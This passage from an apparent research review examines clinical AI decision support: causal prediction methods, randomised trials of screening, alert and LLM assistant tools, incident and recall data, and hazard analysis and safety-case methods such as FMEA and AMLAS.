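Training data can also keep care from improving even when no prediction has influenced them. Challen and colleagues give the example of the withdrawn drug mentioned earlier. Frequent retraining helps only after doctors have changed their practice and the results have reached the records.

*Precision medicine in sepsis*, a 2026 review, warns that models trained on routine records may recommend what clinicians did instead of what would have worked. The review's example is the AI Clinician, software that learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. The software's developers reported lower mortality among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to its suggestions. But doctors may give unusual doses to unusually ill patients, who would die more often whatever the software suggested.

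Past neglect can persist in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if a group of patients has received poor care, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them. Doctors who take this to mean that treatment is futile may then withhold the care the group had lacked. Unlike the cost-based algorithm described earlier, such a model could perpetuate poor care even if its label were recorded perfectly.

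### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

The proposed solution, called prediction under intervention, is to predict the outcome separately for each treatment option. For a patient in group A, the screen would show a 90% risk of death without treatment, 60% with usual treatment and 20% with extra care, so clinicians would see that treatment is not futile.

Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, surveyed ways to produce such predictions. Data from randomised trials are ideal, but ordinary records can serve if researchers adjust for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others. Suppose doctors mostly reserve a drug for severe cases:

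| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases, yet treated patients die more often overall. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by weighting each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Each treated severe case counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times, and each treated mild case counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times. The treated patients then represent all 200 people, with 45 deaths (22.5%). The same calculation for untreated patients gives 60 deaths (30%). G-computation instead fits a model that includes treatment as an input, then calculates each patient's risk with and without treatment. For a severe case here, the risk would be 40% with the drug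 and 50% without it.

These methods depend on three assumptions:

- The records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If nobody had recorded severity, the analysis would compare 33% with 18% and advise against a drug that saves lives. No test on the same data can prove that nothing is missing.
- Some patients of every kind received each option. If hospitals had sent every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, no method could have recovered their risk at home. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often create this problem themselves by offering help to everyone above a fixed risk score, which leaves no untreated high-risk patients for comparison.
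- The treatment means the same thing in the records as it will in use. ECMO data from ten years ago may say little about ECMO today.

These predictions are also hard to test, because each patient receives only one option and nobody sees what would have happened under the others. *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study of cardiovascular risk in New Zealand primary care, obtained varied results and concluded that researchers need to compare estimates from several methods.

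Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that any prediction model built without causal methods may be futile or harmful. They argue that such models aim to predict an outcome, not to show what would change it. This defence is fair where treatment helps high-risk patients most. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it prevents 5 heart attacks per 100 people at 20% risk but only 1 per 100 at 4% risk, so ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit. With ECMO or palliative radiotherapy, ranking by risk can fail to rank by benefit, because some of the patients with the worst outlook may gain a great deal and others nothing. Balcarcel and colleagues accept non-causal models for estimating risk, but not where the estimate influences treatment.

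Even correct predictions for every option don't determine how many patients benefit. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between the use of a model, the clinician's decision, the treatment given and the outcome. Clinicians may modify the model's recommendations, and the hospital may be unable to deliver what they order. In the two-group example, extra care for all of A would save 40 lives. If clinicians ordered it for a random half of those patients and the hospital had room for half of these, it would save about 10. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore think the best test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

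## What have trials in live care found?

A trial with real patients measures a tool's net effect, because its results include both patients helped by good advice and patients harmed by bad advice. The strongest trials assign the tool at random, and most of these have tested image-detection tools.

### Breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two, depending on its estimate of risk, and marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval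 cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
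| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 76 more cancers detected and only seven more false alarms, and its radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

Interval cancers matter because they include the ones that screening missed. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI would pass if the results ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the rate with standard screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed narrowly. Because that range includes an increase, the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

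The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. The figures are consistent with some overdiagnosis. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found a round or two later, and others may never have needed treatment. The 76 extra cancers included 53 that were invasive and 23 that were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation for most of them. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings would also suggest earlier detection.

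The NHS is now recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will last three years and cost £10 million.

AI can also help choose who needs a further scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI rated as high-risk. Those who received an MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure". This comparison shows that MRI helped the women AI selected, but not that AI selects women better than other methods would.

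### Colonoscopy

Early colonoscopy trials were encouraging. In 2020, Repici and colleagues reported that detection software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that most of the gain was in adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

Some later trials have found much smaller gains. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested software at four Taiwanese centres that already had high detection rates (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*). In a trial completed in late 2025, Hüneburg, van Bokhorst and colleagues studied people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer (*Artificial intelligence-assisted detection and optical differentiation of colorectal lesions*). *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*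 covers ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience.

| Trial | Patients analysed | Detection rate with software | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues | 685 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1,356 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Private practices | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Hüneburg and colleagues | 733 | 33.8% | 30.9% |

None of the last three differences was statistically significant, but the software may still have had an effect. The confidence interval in the Lynch syndrome trial runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 10. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials with 38,986 patients and finds that three of the best-studied systems raise detection by 15% to 26% in relative terms.

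Skilled doctors may have less to gain from the software. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies found adenomas in 58.0% of patients with the software and 47.9% without it, while more experienced doctors did not improve significantly. The Norwegian study of deskilling found a similar difference between inexperienced and experienced doctors.

It is also unclear how much the extra adenomas matter. Hsu and colleagues cite evidence that each additional point of adenoma detection is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer between examinations. At that rate, their 5.2-point gain would cut the risk by about 15%. But the evidence comes from comparing doctors with different detection rates, and a doctor who finds more adenomas probably also finds more of the dangerous ones. The software mostly added adenomas of 5 mm or less. The number of advanced adenomas per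 patient (0.26 with software and 0.24 without) and the detection of the flat serrated lesions that worried critics of the Polish study hardly changed.

Detecting more polyps has downsides too. Under US guidelines, 10.4% of the Taiwanese patients in the software group were due another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the others. In the Lynch syndrome trial, two patients in the software group had mild bleeding after doctors removed polyps, and nobody in the other group did. Two cases could easily be due to chance, but removing more polyps gives more opportunities for bleeding.

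### Alerts for patients at risk

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts are few and mostly small. In 2017, Shimabukuro and colleagues reported testing a machine-learning alert in 142 intensive care patients. Six patients (9%) died in the alert group, compared with 16 (21%) in the other group. The true effect is probably much smaller, because there were few deaths and several of the authors worked for the company that made the software.

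Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's sepsis model on 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland. For half of them, the system flagged the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The alert seems to have sped up care, even though the model had done badly in Michigan's accuracy tests. But the result comes from one hospital system, and the pharmacist's response to the alert may account for much of the benefit.

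There is more evidence on alerts for general deterioration. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California that introduced an alert at different times. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and called the hospital when they saw a real problem. Among patients whose scores reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The hospitals did not start in random order, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference. Rossetti and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial in 74 hospital units, covering about 60,000 hospital stays. Their model estimated risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks on a patient. In units where staff saw the scores, the rate of death was about 36% lower. The rate of unplanned transfers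 to intensive care was about 25% higher, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a stepped-wedge trial, in which four stroke centres all began using the same software but at different times. The software checked brain scans for blocked arteries and alerted the treatment team by secure message. Among 243 patients, it shortened the time to clot removal by about 11 minutes. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

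Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six US hospitals to have an alert shown to their clinicians or not. The alert used a fixed rule based on creatinine, not machine learning. Overall, it made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. The worrying result came from the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others.

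This finding is uncertain because the two hospitals contributed only 765 patients, and comparing several subgroups will sometimes produce a large difference by chance. Nobody has established how the alert could have caused the deaths. The trial does show that an alert can give correct information and still fail to help. The more successful systems above had staff whose job was to respond, whereas the kidney alert left the response to the patient's usual clinicians. This difference may be important, although the trials also differed in their patients and diseases.

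### LLM assistants in clinics and emergency departments

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, added an assistant built on GPT-4o to its record system. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which officers had asked the assistant for advice.

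The reviewers judged that 115 of the answers (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, most often an inappropriate drug. Officers followed this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, together more than half. Follow-up found no patient who had been injured by it. The assistant also reduced a risk present in the officer's original notes in 118 consultations, which may include some of those with harmful advice. These figures offer a rare estimate of over-reliance outside an experiment, because they come from ordinary use.

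The same network then ran a randomised trial of a newer version, which gave advice automatically. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The two results probably differ in direction because the trial randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group. One clinic had 1,088 AI patients and 401 others, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics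 with many AI patients, the raw figures would make AI look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the overall result could still be due to chance. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest, between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

Experts who reviewed the notes were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious type of alert, and rated its output as unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases, and the experts judged their response to it justified in 284. In this trial, ignoring good advice therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than following bad advice.

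Clinicians may also stop using an assistant. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, is an early-stage study of SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, in an Israeli emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports results for 1,138 patients over four weeks. One of two parallel units had the system. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But doctors' use fell from 68% to 30%, and the odds that a doctor would open the system fell 28% with each additional hour on shift. The typical patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

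SHAKED's developers have made stronger claims. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), they said the system cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. Admission time is a different measure from total length of stay, and the developers had six months of use to draw on. Still, the published comparison found that consultation time fell by only 9.4 minutes, which could be due to chance.

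### Why do these results look better than the experiments with planted errors?

The results of the eye-tracking study of mammography and of MASAI can both be correct, mainly because software errs less often in real screening than it did in the eye-tracking study. In that study, the software was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, and readers' sensitivity for the cancers it missed fell by 32 percentage points. Suppose a screening programme includes 1,000 women with cancer and its software leaves 100 of the cancers unmarked. With the same fall in sensitivity, readers would miss 32 more of those 100 cancers. They would make up for this if the marks on the other 900 raised their sensitivity by just 3.6 points. Some women in MASAI's AI group may have had cancers that radiologists overlooked because the software had not marked them, but more women benefited.

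The tasks also differ. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific spot that a clinician can inspect quickly. Checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one independently. The trials are consistent with this idea, but none has tested it directly. Treatment failure in primary care also depends on much that happens outside the clinic.

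Safeguards in ordinary care may catch some errors. A pharmacist can question a prescription, and a patient who gets worse can return to the doctor. A second radiologist can catch what the first one missed, but this can't explain much of MASAI's result, because the software in effect replaced the second radiologist for most women in the AI group, which had only about 1.15 radiologist readings per woman.

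### Harms too rare for a trial to detect

Researchers usually choose a trial's size so that it can detect the benefit they hope for. Serious harm is often much less common than the main outcome, so the same trial can easily miss it. For two equal groups, the number of patients needed is roughly

patients per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the rate of harm without the tool and q is the rate with it. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

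| Harm without the tool | Harm with the tool | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 | 3,800 |
| 4 in 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 | 5,800 |
| 4 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

In the Kenyan trial, about 4 in 1,000 patients in the group without AI died or went to hospital. With roughly 4,700 patients in each group, the trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of that rate. Detecting a 25% rise would have taken about 140,000 patients in total. Each clinical officer saw about 90 patients, and a correlation of only 0.01 between the outcomes of patients seen by the same officer would nearly double the numbers required. Agweyu and colleagues similarly estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. They call the assistant "safe"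 in their summary, but warn in their discussion that finding no difference doesn't prove equal safety.

If a trial finds no harm among n patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For SHAKED's 1,138 patients, this would be about 1 in 380 if doctors had used the system for all of them. But only one unit had the system, and use there fell to 30%, so the study can't rule out a considerably higher rate.

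Harm that affects only some patients is even harder to detect. Suppose a tool doubles the risk of a serious event for one patient in ten and changes nothing for the rest. If the rate was 4 in 1,000, it would rise to only 4.4 in 1,000 overall, and a trial would need about 410,000 patients in each group to detect the increase. EDITH would be too small even if all 700,000 women took part.

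## How often have patients been harmed in practice?

Nobody knows how often machine-learning decision support harms patients. Trials are too small to count rare injuries, and nobody keeps a complete record of the injuries or of how often clinicians use the tools. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) drew together incident reports, recalls, experiments and field studies, but could not establish an overall rate of harm from them.

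### Why there is no rate

In the US, the main source of data on these harms is MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. It is a passive system, so the FDA waits for reports instead of looking for injuries. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that could cause either if it happened again, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a 2024 protocol for a review, gives several reasons why people don't report device problems. They may not connect the injury with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work where reporting is rare.

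Calculating a rate also requires a count of uses. For a physical product, sales can stand in for this count. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel used in radiotherapy, uses the manufacturer's yearly sales figures. Sales would be less informative for software, because one licence might cover ten scans or a million.

Lastly, someone has to work out whether the tool caused the injury. Reports seldom separate the algorithm from the scanner, the data connection and the person using them. The rate would be

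injuries caused per use = (injury reports × share the tool caused) ÷ (share of injuries reported × uses)

Usually only the number of injury reports for a tool is public, which isn't enough to work out how often the tool injures patients. For example, a tool with ten injury reports in a million uses would have injured one patient if hospitals reported every injury and the tool caused only one of them. It would have injured 1,000 if hospitals reported one injury in a hundred and the tool caused every injury, reported or not.

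Records elsewhere are generally harder to use. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) looked at the databases of 20 regulators. Some were closed to the public, and most did not label which devices used AI, so researchers had to search for products by name.

### What people have reported to the FDA

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to FDA-cleared AI devices. Of these, 857 were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned just two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose meter. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unsafe, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

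Both people whose deaths are recorded in the database used the glucose meter. In one case the family said the death had nothing to do with the meter, and in the other there was no sign that it did, so these deaths can't be used to judge the danger of AI. The reports also lack facts that an investigator would need, as none of the 943 included the location of the event and about a third had no date.

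Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices on the FDA's list up to July 2023. They found 489 reports about 36 of the devices: 458 of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. They probably missed some reports, because they matched reports to devices by the FDA's clearance or approval number, which many reports omit.

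The other 655 devices had no matching reports, but that is weak evidence that they are safe. Babic and colleagues give the example of a platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely. It had only two reports, but in both the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered serious harm, though someone easily could have.

An earlier analysis, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, covered 266 reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021. About 16% described actual harm to a patient. The most striking result concerned how people used the devices:

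| Main problem | Reports | Reports of harm to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| How someone used it | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Problems of use were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). But only 25 of the 248 device problems were algorithm errors, so this is not a comparison between users and algorithms. Most device problems were failures to capture data, such as scans that stopped midway, and one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. More than half of the reported harms were extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan.

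The 56% may also be too high. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction that could have hurt someone, but a clinician who enters the wrong setting and notices in time has little reason to tell anyone. Problems of use may therefore be recorded in the database mainly when a patient was harmed.

### Recalls

In a recall, a company corrects a product or takes it off the market, sometimes before the product has hurt anyone. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The eventual share will be higher, because the newest devices had been on sale for only a few months.

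| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about clinical studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Companies recalled standalone software, the category closest to decision support, much less often than products that combine software with hardware, such as scanners and implants. Standalone software may be safer, or its wrong predictions may be harder to notice than a broken machine.

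Ren and colleagues also collected problem reports from MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common type of problem among recalled devices was usage, meaning that someone had not used the device as its maker expected. Usage problems were reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, compared with 11 for software faults and 10 for wrong or unexpected output. Devices with a reported usage problem had an estimated 3.3 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so the true association could be very large or absent.

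Ren and colleagues write in their summary that usage problems most often "triggered recalls", but their data don't show this. They recorded whether anyone had ever reported a usage problem with a device and whether its maker had recalled it, but not whether one led to the other. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report or safety notice.

Lin and colleagues examined the stated reasons for recalls. In their sample, companies had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, with one device accounting for 27 of the recalls. Software was involved in 85 of the 113. In one case, a program could bring up another patient's images when a doctor compared scans. In another, low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment. Few of the examples concern a model's prediction, and they also include a probe handle that might crack and grease that left marks on head scans.

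### Safety information missing from the start

Incident reports are easier to interpret if doctors know which patients a tool was tested on and what errors to expect. Companies' public summaries often omit this information. Lin and colleagues found no assessment of bias, such as separate results for men and women, in the summaries for 631 of the 691 devices (91.3%), and no safety assessment for 496 (71.8%). A company may have done an assessment without reporting it, but a hospital can't tell from the summary.

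Summaries included a bias assessment for 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, up from 2.5% of those cleared earlier, but the share with a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

### Three kinds of incident

On 18 January 2019, a hospital patient had a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. The result was negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and after another scan, doctors concluded that the first result had been wrong. They urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries. HeartFlow reported the event to the FDA as an injury, but after its own investigation it blamed a human analyst, not the software.

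Babic and colleagues therefore think that "injury" was the wrong category. The distinction matters for deciding what to repair, but their view is debatable because the product still gave the patient's doctors a false negative. The public account of the cause also comes from the company that sold the analysis.

A second report, from an anonymous member of the public or hospital employee, concerned software that recommends insulin doses. The writer said that it lowered patients' blood sugar about twice as fast as other hospitals did. The writer also said that some patients developed abnormal heart tracings, some needed a breathing tube and one died. The report gave no details of individual patients, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events. The dosing algorithm may have been dangerous, but very ill patients might also have had the same complications if their blood sugar had fallen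 more slowly.

Five further reports involved a home ECG device that showed a normal heart rhythm while users were having a heart attack. At least one user delayed seeking emergency care and later learned that a main artery was completely blocked. The device checks only for irregular rhythms and can't detect heart attacks, so the normal results may have been correct. The manufacturer classed the events as user errors. These users were consumers, but doctors can also wrongly take a normal result to mean that the patient is well.

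Cases like these are useful because they reveal failures that a tool's designers may not have tested for. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

### Why the clinician's name goes on the error

The most worrying errors described in earlier sections are those a clinician accepts, and these are the least likely to appear in any database. Suppose detection software leaves a cancer unmarked, and a radiologist who might have spotted it alone passes the mammogram as normal. When the cancer is diagnosed a year later, reviewers find the radiologist's signed report. The file may not show what the software displayed, and nobody can know what the radiologist would have decided without it. The hospital will probably record the case as a cancer the radiologist missed.

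The formal division of responsibility encourages this. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises that AI should support clinical judgement and not replace it, unless someone has explicitly authorised otherwise. On that view, a clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion has made a clinical decision. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society that clinicians could bear all legal responsibility for a defective system (see the later section on the law).

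Often there is also no malfunction to report. Babic and colleagues point out that a tool may be working properly even if it gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease. Poor calibration shows up only across many patients, so a report about one patient can't reveal it. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without filing a report.

Negligence claims are another possible record of harm, but a claim is only an allegation. Claims also come long after the events, and most injured patients never make one.

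Existing categories may also hide claims that involve AI. A freedom-of-information request asked NHS Resolution for claims in which software or AI was a primary cause. NHS Resolution's entry for the request, *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities*, lists those three categories as the causes. A claim that a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis from a working tool does not clearly fit any of them.

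### Patients whom the tools protected

Even a perfect count of injuries would not show whether patients were worse off with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year in the US. If a tool prevents some of these errors, nobody reports the patients who stayed well as a result. An incident database can therefore grow as a tool spreads, even while the tool reduces harm overall.

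Researchers can better estimate how often patients are harmed by reviewing a series of ordinary cases, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong, because they then know how many cases they have examined. The Swedish ECG study and the review of Kenyan consultations, both described earlier, did this, and the Kenyan review also counted benefits. Each covers only one kind of tool in one setting, so neither gives a general rate of injury.

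## How can a tool be shown to be safe before it is used?

A hospital can't use incident records to predict how often a new tool will injure patients, so the hospital and the maker have to look for dangers before anyone relies on it. They usually start by listing what could go wrong. Next, they test the software on past patient records, then on current patients without showing clinicians the output, and finally in a small live study.

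For example, among 1,000 patients, the sepsis alert described earlier flags 80 of the 100 who have sepsis and 90 of the 900 who do not. Suppose that without the alert, staff recognise 70 of the 100 cases in time: 60 of the 80 that it would flag and 10 of the 20 that it would miss.

### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a situation that could harm a patient, and a cause is whatever brings it about. A control is a measure that makes the hazard less likely or less harmful. The residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place, judged by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Safety teams record all of this in a hazard log. The log for the sepsis alert might begin with these entries:

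| Hazard | Cause | Control | Evidence needed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's sepsis goes untreated because the lack of an alert reassures staff | The model misses 20 of 100 cases | Never display "low risk"; keep routine sepsis checks for everyone | Treatment times for missed cases, with and without the alert | Busy staff may still check less |
| Staff ignore a true alert | 90 of 170 alerts are false, which causes fatigue | Block repeat alerts; make one nurse per shift responsible for responding | Alerts per shift; response rates over several months | Fatigue may return when staffing is short |
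| The model misses more sepsis in one group of patients | Too few examples, or late diagnoses in the training records | Retrain the model, or don't use it for that group | Sensitivity in each group, with labels that doctors have checked | Small groups give uncertain results |
| Scores stay low because blood results have stopped arriving | The link to the laboratory fails | Show "no score" when results are out of date; return to a paper checklist | A test in which engineers cut the link on purpose | A partial failure may go unnoticed |

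One of two common methods for filling in such a log is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The team takes each part of the system, asks how it could fail and works out what the effects would be. It usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. A broken laboratory link might score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 and a false alarm 3 × 9 × 2 = 54.

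Multiplying the three scores can produce a misleading ranking. A fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, which ranks below the false alarm. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) also warn in *The medical algorithmic audit* that FMEA has problems with reproducibility and completeness. They value it as a guide to careful thought, not as a way to decide whether a tool is acceptable.

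A bowtie diagram starts with a single event in the middle. Its causes go on the left, with the controls that might prevent it, and its consequences go on the right, with the controls that might limit the damage. A bowtie is therefore better for examining one failure with many causes, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is better for finding failures across a whole system.

Abdelwanis and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, put automation bias at the centre of a bowtie diagram, between its causes and consequences, which they drew from a literature review. They proposed preventive measures for the design of the software and others to limit harm after it is introduced. They did not measure how well any of these work, and they recommend that future research do so.

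A bowtie diagram of automation bias can also make the clinician's check look more reliable than it is. Many safety plans rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes, so the diagram shows this check as a control, even though automation bias weakens it. In the sepsis example, a team might assume that staff will still catch 10 of the 20 missed cases because they do so now. If the alert makes staff less watchful, they may catch only 4.

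### Building a safety case

A hazard log lists dangers and their controls, and a safety case is the argument that these controls together make the tool safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The top claim for the sepsis alert might be that it is acceptably safe on the adult wards of one hospital, provided nurses continue their routine checks. The team divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

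The best-known method for arguing that machine learning is safe comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each of which produces one part of the safety argument.

| Stage | What the team has to justify | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet | Warn staff early enough to treat sepsis on adult wards |
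| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and for coping with unusual inputs | Catch at least 80% of cases, even if one blood result is missing |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Records from similar wards, with diagnoses that doctors have checked |
| 4. Model learning | How developers chose and adjusted the model | A log of why they accepted 90 false alarms to catch 80 cases |
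| 5. Verification | That the model meets each target on data its developers have not seen | A separate team tests it on other patients |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still meets its requirements inside the real system | Scores arrive on time, and staff can tell when there is no score |

The team repeats earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. For example, if verification shows that the model misses sepsis in older women, the team may have to return to the data stage. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate that stage with DeepMind's kidney-injury model, which was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. A written requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the imbalance before training began.

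AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given, so a model could pass every stage and still be unsafe if those requirements are wrong. Under the guidance, teams should consider automation bias when they decide what the model must do, but no stage involves measuring how clinicians respond.

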